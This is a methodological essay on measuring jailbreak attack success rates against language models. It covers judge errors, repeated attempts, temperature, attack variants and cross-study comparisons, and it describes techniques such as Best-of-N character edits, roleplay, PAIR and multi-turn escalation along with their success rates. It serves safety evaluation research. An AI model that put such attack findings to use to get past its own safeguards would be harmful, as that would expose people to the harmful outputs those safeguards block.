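False alarms matter most for models that rarely fail. If 2% of attacks truly succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 will label 11.6% of attacks successful, and about five out of six of those labels will be wrong. A defence that reduced the true success rate to zero would appear to leave it at 10%.

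#### Four judges on the same replies

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Its precision and recall figures imply that people considered about 45% of the replies harmful. The last two columns of the table below show the false positive rates and success rates that these figures also imply.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR it would report |
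|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A tester who used Qwen2.5-3B to judge replies would conclude that these attacks almost never work, although nearly half of them did. The three general-purpose models are small, so these results are not evidence against larger ones, but a tester with limited hardware might well choose a small one. Qwen2.5-7B was right 94% of the time when it marked a reply as harmful, but it missed five out of six harmful replies.

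#### Errors that differ between real models

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe a real case that resembles the hypothetical two-system example. OpenAI researchers had compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models, on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Automatic judges gave o1 a safety score of about 87.5% and Claude 78.9%, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.004). Human review gave 92% and 90%, not a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.38). The automatic judges had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much. The automatic scores are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

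They also compared the HarmBench classifier with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge on 5.27 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge could change the rankings. It differed even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so a fine-tuned version of a familiar model may need its own check. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

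### Incoherent text after token edits

Phrase search can mistake the off-topic or garbled replies to edited prompts for successes, and so may a classifier trained mostly on fluent refusals and fluent harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that such classifier errors may inflate the success rates of attacks with nonsense suffixes. They also note that the developers of the 2023 classifier that Nguyen and colleagues later used found that it had marked replies containing only special tokens as harmful.

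A judge should also see the original request, not the edited one. If an edit changes "locks" to "socks", a judge that sees only the edited request can't tell that advice on socks is off-topic.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest human check of this problem. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and collected 6,642 human labels. One attack, Best-of-N (BoN), makes random character edits to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Among the attacks compared on Gemma 3 1B, BoN had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. With so many tries, BoN is very likely to find a reply that the judge wrongly labels harmful, whether or not it also finds one that is harmful.

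The study also reports that four common judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance on replies that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful. The researchers labelled these replies and balanced the set so that half were truly harmful. Any judge that makes the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will mark nearly everything in such a set as harmful, and so be right about half the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on some of these replies, but 88% to 90% on the broader sets that Mu and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* used.

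More worryingly, few of the flagged replies were harmful. According to the study's counts, people rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22%. The text reverses the two percentages, but it also reports that the number of replies fell steadily from the least to the most harmful rating, which fits the counts. The low share is partly due to the large number of attempts, since even rare mistakes add up over thousands of mostly harmless replies.

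Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark built this way leaves out subtler harms, such as propaganda, that may be hardest to detect.

### Stories after roleplay

Roleplay usually produces fluent replies, so a check for gibberish doesn't help. The typical false alarm is a harmless reply in which a model playing a villain may gloat, swear and promise to help but gives no instructions. Souly and colleagues give an example in which a character gleefully welcomes a request and then only splits the request's words into a list. An earlier GPT-based judge and a moderation tool both counted this as a complete success, while StrongREJECT scored it 0.

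A story can also hide real harm from a judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting had changed the style but not the harm.

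The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful replies when they were written as stories, compared with six when they were not. The sample is small, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but three of the four judges missed more harmful replies when they were stories. Llama Guard did not, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18% of the harmless replies.

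These results make it plausible that the classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment missed some harmful stories when it scored DeepInception at 0%, but they don't prove it, because that experiment used a different classifier. They also mean that a roleplay attack can look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on the judge. A phrase search counts every story as a success, while a classifier that has learned to recognise instructions may miss the same instructions in dialogue.

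Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. JailbreakRadar, one of the judges Mu tested, counts a fictionalised answer as a success if it makes useful progress on the original request. By that standard, a scene about a chemist is a success if the chemist explains a real procedure, but not if the chemist only threatens to use it. A judge that looks for menacing language could give the opposite verdict in both cases.

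### What a human check can establish

Human labels also depend on the instructions given to labellers. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. Souly and colleagues assessed whether the reply would be useful to an attacker, so they could judge the same code nearly worthless. The intent standard suits a test of refusal training, while the usefulness standard is a better measure of practical danger, though even specific and convincing instructions may not work.

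Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new attack or defence check about 100 replies by hand. That is enough to catch a serious failure, such as a judge that counts a translation of the request as an answer, but too few to detect small differences, because a proportion estimated from 100 replies has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

The sample should include replies that the judge marked as failures. Checking only the supposed successes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did to save labelling effort, measures false alarms but can't find harmful replies the judge missed. For roleplay in particular, those misses may be the larger error.

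## Attempts, settings and variants behind a success rate

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate depends on how many replies the tester collected for each request, the settings used, and how many versions of the attack were tried.

Researchers who study random token edits usually report average-case robustness, or how often the model still responds correctly after a typical edit. Jailbreak researchers usually study worst-case robustness, or whether any prompt the attacker could try gets a harmful answer. If a model refuses 98 of 100 misspelled versions of a harmful request, its average-case robustness on that request is 98%, but its worst-case robustness is zero.

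Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, combines the two in a metric for decisions such as "refuse" or "comply". It takes the worst case over edits and the average over prompts:

*R* = average over prompts *x* of [1 − max over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of 𝟙{*h*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x′*)}]

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's decision on prompt *x*, and *B*(*x*) contains every prompt within a chosen number of edits of *x*. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. A prompt scores 1 if no allowed edit changes the decision and 0 if any does. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, but for 30 of them at least one allowed edit makes it comply. Then *R* is 0.70, however rare those edits are.

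Maloyan proves that *R* limits a model's vulnerability *V*, the probability that an attack drawn from a given set produces a bad output:

*V* ≤ 1 − *R*

In the example, such attacks can succeed at most 30% of the time. The proof is short. A successful attack is itself an allowed edit that changes the decision, so it can succeed only on prompts that already score 0. This requires three assumptions:

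- The model never gives a bad output to an unedited prompt. If it does so for a share β of prompts, the limit rises to β + 1 − *R*.
- Every attack stays within the allowed edits.
- A bad output always means that the decision changed, which follows from the first assumption.

A few typos in a harmful request can satisfy these conditions, but a roleplay prompt adds far too much text to count as a small edit. Maloyan states that the proof does not cover jailbreaks, and offers a curve fitted to data for them, without a guarantee. The thesis also tests other attacks: instructions that manipulate a model acting as a judge, hidden triggers planted during training, and attacks on agents that use tools. It therefore provides a useful definition for token edits but does not measure how they affect refusals.

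*R* is also hard to measure. A request of 100 characters has 9,400 possible single substitutions if each character can become any of 94 others, and about 44 million pairs of substitutions. A tester who tries only some of them may miss the one that works, so a measured *R* is more likely to be too high than too low. For the same reason, an attack that fails 90% of the time shows only that *R* is at most 0.90 under Maloyan's assumptions.

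### One attempt and many

The metric is based on the assumption that the model always makes the same decision on the same prompt. When output is partly random, a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so the number of attempts matters even if the prompt never changes.

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a request succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *K* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is:

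P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

With *p* at 0.01, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

A one-shot ASR uses one reply to each request, while a best-of-*K* ASR counts a request as broken if any of *K* replies succeeds. The rows of the table differ only in this counting, and the model is equally safe in all of them. A judge's false alarms also accumulate over the *K* replies, so a large *K* needs a more accurate judge.

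Repeated attempts must also be able to produce different replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake of this kind in their own tests in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks used a fixed template, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts per request were one attempt repeated, apart from small numerical differences in how the software ran. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. They now recommend checking for repetition by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in most of the new results.

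This check matters especially for roleplay. Random typos change the prompt on each attempt, so replies can vary even under greedy decoding. A fixed roleplay prompt under greedy decoding gives nearly the same reply every time, so a "best-of-100" rate would effectively be a one-shot rate.

#### Requiring every attempt to succeed

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* evaluations mark it as harmful, which is stricter than requiring just one. If each of ten independent evaluations has a 0.9 probability of marking it as harmful, all ten will do so only 35% of the time, but at least one almost certainly will.

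One study ran four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 eliminated the drop, so it came from the judge giving different verdicts on repeated calls and doesn't show that the jailbreaks were unreliable. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a result by ten percentage points.

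The strict count helps find borderline verdicts, but it is a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, because an attacker who needs only one harmful answer has succeeded even if the same prompt fails the next nine times.

### When some requests are harder than others

The formula holds for a single request. Testers often have only an average success rate across many requests, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer.

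Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. After 392 attempts at each request, nearly all of the first half and none of the second will be broken, or about 50% in total. More attempts would barely raise that total, because almost all the remaining requests never succeed. The formula predicts 98% because it applies the average success rate of 1% to every request.

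Zhang and colleagues' results show how large this error can be. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, changing the characters at random each time. These are the results without any added defence, beside what the formula would predict from the average:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Prediction for 100 attempts | Measured after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
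| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.32% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.39% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.28% | 98.7% | 62% |

On Gemma, 38 of the 100 requests survived every attempt. The 4.28% average hides the difference between these requests and those that broke easily.

Averages can also mislead when used to compare defences. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma, a defence in which the model checks its own input stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 attempts per request, the self-check had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The percentages imply that about 20 attempts succeeded against the self-check, spread over 12 requests, and about 440 against the classifier, all on 10 requests. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, but the self-check's much better average gave it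 no advantage against a persistent attacker.

#### Predicting more attempts than anyone has made

Estimating *p* separately for each request, applying the formula to each, and averaging the results also works badly, because a small *p* can be mistaken for zero. If a request's true *p* is 0.005, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The tester would then estimate its *p* as zero and predict that no attempt will ever succeed, although 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

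Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. For random changes to letters and capitals on Llama-3.1-8B, the request-by-request method predicted 81.1%, while the true rate was 97.6% according to the HarmBench classifier.

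Their alternative assumes that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how many requests are very hard to break, with a lower α meaning more of them. If *n* is the number of attempts already made and *N* the larger number of interest, the prediction is:

ASR at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 70% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.5. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 30% by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.316. That leaves 9.5% of requests on which the attack still fails, so the predicted ASR is 90.5%.

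On Llama-3.1-8B, this method predicted 96.4%, much closer to the true 97.6%. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the request-by-request method. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means risk grows quickly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

#### Why the curve has no simple shape

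*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law to success rates, in which the negative logarithm of the ASR is proportional to *N* raised to a fixed negative power. This looks inconsistent with the formula for a single request, where the failure rate falls exponentially with *N*, which is much faster.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both can be true. Each request follows its own exponential curve, but a few have such a small *p* that they take a very large number of attempts to break. If there are enough of these requests, and the distribution of *p* follows a power law near zero, the average success rate also follows a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data because every request broke within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

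The power law may be only an approximation. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. On this account, earlier reports that the curve eventually becomes exponential may reflect the limited number of requests in a benchmark, because once only a few hard requests remain unbroken, their individual curves determine the end of the average curve. Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and ran a smaller check with character edits, so the details may differ for ordinary typos.

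Biroli also separates the number of edited versions of a request, *N*, from the number of replies to each version, *M*, which testers often combine. Suppose one edited version in ten has a 50% chance of success per reply and the rest have none. Testing ten versions with one reply each succeeds at least once 40% of the time. Testing one version with ten replies succeeds only 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten that version can't work. Both tests use ten replies, so a paper that reports only "ten attempts" leaves out how they were divided between versions and replies, which can change the success rate.

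### Why 0.89 and 0.31 were not comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known comparison of jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B, published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for generation exploitation, which changes how the model samples its output but not the request, and 0.31 for GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the request. They concluded that their own method, generation exploitation, was more effective.

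Generation exploitation had more chances than GCG to produce a harmful reply. For each request, the researchers collected eight replies under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and a judge then decided whether it was harmful, so the 0.89 was close to a best-of-392 rate. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and collected one reply to the final prompt, so the 0.31 was a one-shot rate.

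By the formula above, a method that works on only 1% of attempts would reach a 98% success rate with 392 attempts. The figures therefore can't show that either attack is better. For a fair test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing the best of 392 replies with the best of 392 suffixes from different steps of the GCG search.

#### What temperature changed

To test how much the sampling settings themselves mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used the same 100 harmful requests and the same 49 combinations of settings, but collected 49 replies to each request under each combination. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study stopped at 1.0.

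On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate also rose somewhat, so temperature had a more direct effect on that model.

Looking at individual requests helps explain the 13B result. At low temperatures, a request tends to succeed either almost always or almost never. Higher temperatures lower the success rate of many requests that work at low temperatures but give others a small chance of success. In an extreme hypothetical case, 20% of requests always succeed at a low temperature and the rest never do, while at a high temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 attempts, it is still 20% at the low temperature but almost 100% at the high one.

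#### The plain request as a baseline

If repetition can have such a large effect, a jailbreak's best-of-*K* rate should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of attempts and no jailbreak. In a large comparison, Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with roughly 50 attempts each, but their baseline for Llama 2 7B, which was 0.31, used one attempt per request. Chouldechova and colleagues later provided a baseline with the same number of attempts as the jailbreaks.

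Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same 160 requests unchanged, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison, LAA, reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests could therefore come from the extra attempts.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not closely comparable because the two studies used different judges. The 0.83 is also a poor measure of danger, since many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 can also be incoherent, which may cause judging errors.

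Random edits need the same kind of baseline, because Vega and colleagues' main comparison gave each request 25 chances with edits but only one without.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together are enough to make success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are sensible to compare. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival with a new drug against three-year survival with the old one, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing a best-of-392 success rate with a one-shot rate has the same flaw, even with a perfect judge.

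The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its intended quantity accurately. Judges that make more mistakes on one model than another can violate this condition, as can badly chosen requests. The 160 requests included ten in a category for political activities that OpenAI's rules supposedly prohibited. Of these ten, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break the rules if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable, so a model that answered all ten might have done little wrong.

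They recommend that, before running a test, testers specify what counts as success, which population of requests the sample represents, and what the attacker can do. The attacker's capabilities include the number of attempts, access to the weights and control over settings such as temperature. Someone running a downloaded model can raise the temperature to 2.0, while someone who can only use a company's chatbot may be unable to.

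The conditions also apply to comparisons within a single study. If attacks succeed more often on requests about adult content than on those about crime, the model may be weaker on adult content, or the crime requests may be more extreme. Researchers rarely match the difficulty of requests across topics, so such differences are hard to interpret.

### Different versions of the same attack

Many attacks come in several versions, and authors often report only the most successful one. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests for which at least one version succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. The first figure can be much higher, because a different version may work for each request.

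Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report beside the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best version is from the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all versions perform equally and approaches 1 if only one of many works well. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one version breaks:

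UC = requests broken by any tested version / all requests

They tested PAIR, which comes with three templates that tell the model rewriting the request how to make its case: through roleplay, through logical argument or by appealing to an authority. Each template ran for one, two or three rounds on 100 HarmBench requests. The results for Mistral-7B, according to the HarmBench classifier, were:

| Template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
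|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| Any of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best of the nine combinations reached 69%, and their mean was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. The UC is 88%. Reporting only the 69% would overstate how well PAIR usually works and understate how many requests it can break.

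A paper that tested only the roleplay template could report a success rate anywhere from 19% to 53%, depending on the number of rounds. Roleplay succeeded slightly more often than logical appeal after one round and slightly less often after three. With 100 requests, neither gap is large enough to rank the two.

#### What the two measures leave open

The VSM depends heavily on which versions a researcher includes. Much of the 0.425 VSM comes from counting one-round and two-round runs as separate versions, although few attackers would stop early if they could continue. With only the three-round runs, the mean is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.145. Adding a useless version would raise the VSM without changing what the attack can do, so the VSM is informative only alongside a full list of the versions tested.

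UC has the opposite weakness, because adding versions can raise it but never lower it. It is a best-of-*K* rate in which the attempts use different templates. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between 69% and 88% as evidence that the templates work on different requests. However, if every request had been equally difficult and the three templates had succeeded independently at their measured rates, at least one would have succeeded on 49% of requests after one round, 79% after two and 93% after three. The actual figures were 48%, 75% and 88%.

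Chance could therefore explain most of the gain from combining templates. Running the best template three times might have produced a similar rise. That control would show whether variety matters or the attacker just needs more tries, but the study ran each template only once.

The gaps were also large for an attack that writes the request in an invented code. Across 36 settings on Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting broke 2.7% of requests and the best broke 17%, while 43% of requests were broken by at least one setting. The 43% reflects 36 attempts per request, compared with one attempt for the 17%.

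Researchers could apply the same measures to the system prompt, since an ordinary personality or job description in it can shift a jailbreak's success rate by tens of percentage points. They would need to keep those results separate from results for different attack templates, because a company controls its own system prompt but not the template an attacker uses.

### Reporting a curve instead of a number

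Plotting success against the number of attempts removes the need to choose a single *K* and can show when one attack overtakes another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to text succeeded less often than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but more often after 15. By 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 92.6% for random changes and 75.2% for the generator.

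To draw such a curve, a tester first collects *M* replies to each request, where *M* is at least the largest *K* of interest. It is best to collect all *M*, even after one succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that stopping based on one judge's verdicts can affect which replies a different judge assesses later.

If *c* of the *M* replies succeed, the chance that a random selection of *K* includes at least one success is:

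1 − C(*M* − *c*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*)

C(*M*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* replies from *M*. Suppose two of ten replies succeed and *K* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three replies, and 56 of them include no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The tester calculates this estimate for each request and averages the results to get one point on the curve, then uses the same replies to calculate the points for other values of *K*.

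#### Confidence intervals

The interval around each point should reflect the number of requests, not the number of replies. A tester who collects 100 replies to each of 100 requests has 10,000 replies, but replies to the same request are closely related, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

A common solution is the bootstrap. The tester draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole curve. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each *K* form the interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled both requests and replies, which also accounts for the randomness of the replies. To compare two attacks, the tester should use the same resampled requests for both and calculate the interval for the difference, since a request that is hard for one attack tends to be hard for the other.

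The number of broken requests is enough to calculate an approximate confidence interval for a single best-of-*K* rate. The table shows intervals for results from both classes of attack, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Each result is based on 100 requests.

| Attack and model | Attempts per request | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random character edits, Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 4.3% | Needs the count for each request |
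| | 100 | 62% | 52–71% |
| PAIR with roleplay template, Mistral-7B | 1 round | 19% | 13–28% |
| | 2 rounds | 42% | 33–52% |
| | 3 rounds | 53% | 43–62% |

The rows can't show whether typos or roleplay is more dangerous, because the models and judges differ. An "attempt" also means something different for each attack. Each random edit is drawn independently of earlier failures, while each round of PAIR builds on the model's previous reply.

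On the PAIR curve, later rounds seem to work better than the first, so the formula for independent attempts would underestimate the success rate of this kind of roleplay attack. If every round had been an independent attempt with a 19% chance of success, three rounds would have broken at most 47% of requests, and fewer if some requests were harder than others. The measured rate was 53%. The other two templates exceeded their limits by more, with 55% against 43% for logical appeal and 69% against 56% for authority endorsement.

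A roleplay test with a fixed prompt needs a different scale, such as the number of replies sampled at a stated temperature. If the tester varies the character, they should report both the number of characters and the number of replies sampled for each. In every case, a second curve for the plain request, with the same number of replies and settings, shows how much the edit or role raises the success rate beyond what repeated sampling achieves alone.

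#### Beyond the measured range

A request that fails in all 100 attempts may still succeed in later ones. Its *p* could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate another 100 attempts would probably include a success. Biroli's analysis keeps such requests and treats them as not yet broken, because dropping them would understate the model's robustness and counting them as unbreakable would overstate it.

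Predictions for larger budgets need wider intervals than the measured part of the curve. Feng and colleagues' formula for the interval around their prediction includes only the uncertainty in α. In the earlier example, 70% of requests had broken after 100 attempts, and the prediction for 1,000 was 90.5%. If the standard error of α is 0.05, the formula gives an interval of 88% to 92%. But with 159 requests, the 70% is uncertain by about seven points either way, which alone would move the prediction between 88% and 93%. The interval should include both sources of error, which a bootstrap that refits α each time would do.

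## Comparing results across models and test setups

A curve with sound intervals can show which of two attacks works better within one study. Readers more often want to compare models that different organisations tested, and most of all to know whether open-weight models are easier to break than closed ones. The best-known comparisons provide less direct evidence on this than their headlines suggest, because the requests, attacks and filters differ as well as the models.

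### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

Chang and colleagues at Cisco sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single prompts from a private collection. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo attack each model in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, adapting its messages to the model's replies. The attacks covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, including role-play. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the conversations. The table shows success rates in percent.

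| Model | Single prompts | Conversations, all strategies | Conversations, role-play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Phi-4 | 6.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 6.3 | 39.7 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 25.9 | 19.8 |
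| Average | 13.1 | 64.2 | 61.7 |

Attacks on every model succeeded more often in conversations than with single prompts, from 1.7 times as often for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Chang and colleagues, who put the range at 2 to 10, attribute the rise to models failing to maintain their safeguards over a long exchange. That may be part of the reason, but the single prompts and the conversations used different sets of requests, and an attacker who can respond to each refusal has several attempts instead of one.

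Role-play was on average the least successful of the five strategies, although the others reached only 63.7% to 65.7%. The test has no control conversations in which the attacker simply kept asking, so it can't show how much the role contributed beyond persistence. It also doesn't compare rates for the same requests with and without token edits.

The number of conversations per model is unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 across all models, which would leave about 12 for each combination of model and strategy. Their role-play rate for Llama 3.3, 87.37%, can't come from so few conversations. Since 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations, 499 is more likely the number per model. Each overall rate would then have a margin of error of up to about four percentage points, and each role-play rate up to about ten.

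Gemma's low rate in conversation may be due to limited ability rather than better safety training, the explanation Chang and colleagues give. With one billion parameters, it was by far the smallest model tested, and it did worse than four of the other seven on single prompts. A model that loses track of a long conversation may be unable to give a harmful answer, and a judge would count that as a successful defence.

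Chang and colleagues also compare gpt-oss's 6.3% failure rate in Cisco's tests with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time and so failed 1.8% to 4.0% of the time. They call the results roughly consistent, and both failure rates are low. Still, the gap between Cisco's and OpenAI's results for gpt-oss is larger than the gap between gpt-oss and GLM-4.5-Air in Cisco's single-prompt results.

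### Cisco's test of closed models

Six months later, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported a similar test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The two reports used different setups, so their results are not directly comparable.

| | Open-weight models (2025) | Closed models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts per model | 1,024, chosen at random | 2,006, chosen partly because they tend to work |
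| Success rates on single prompts | 6.3–22.0% | 2.2–64.9% |
| Unit counted in multi-turn tests | Conversation | Attack, with about 4.8 per conversation |
| Multi-turn success rates | 25.9–92.8% | 7.9–88.3% |
| Average multi-turn rate | 64.2% | 27.5% |

The requests changed between the reports and many of the closed models were newer, so neither of the following comparisons between open-weight and closed models is sound. The averages in the last row, which give every model equal weight, suggest that open-weight models are more than twice as vulnerable as closed ones. However, Amazon's three closed Nova models failed on 34% to 65% of single prompts, more than any open-weight model in the earlier test.

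The two reports may also count different units. If Cisco reused its 96 goals, testing 15 models would produce 1,440 conversations, close to the 1,456 that Conley and Chang report. Using five strategies for each goal would also explain why a conversation contains nearly five attacks. An "attack" in the later report would then be roughly equivalent to a "conversation" in the earlier one. If an attack is instead a single message, the closed models' rates understate how often a whole conversation succeeded.

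Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. That 45-point drop is larger than the apparent gap between open and closed models, whose averages differ by 37 points. Conley and Chang also say that their results do not describe finished products with system prompts and content filters, although any filter built into a developer's hosted service was presumably still running.

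Role-play had the highest success rate against the closed models, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. In the earlier test, escalation did slightly better than role-play. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies, with a gap of 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models for a single strategy.

The later report has a category called token exploitation, in which 22.6% of single prompts succeeded, close to the 23.7% for direct attempts to override the model's instructions. Each category contains different prompts, so the rates reflect both the effect of the technique and the difficulty of the requests.

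### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that tests models on both harmful and harmless requests. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which applies common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. The launch chart shows 26 of the 56 models tested.

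The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can decide a ranking, as this invented example with an arithmetic mean shows:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score if refusals count for 2/3 | Score if refusals count for 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
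| Model A | 95% | 60% | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 85.0 | 83.8 |

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own hardware without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' services. It aims to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. The unequal treatment suits that aim because such a person can run an open-weight model without classifiers but can't remove them from a closed one.

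The same choice makes the index a poor measure of refusal training. If an open-weight model scores below a closed one, the cause could be weaker training, the lack of a filter, or both. A filter that blocks harmless requests lowers the other half of the closed model's score, so filtering doesn't always help. A company that adds its own filter to an open-weight model also can't use the index to estimate how safe the filtered model is likely to be.

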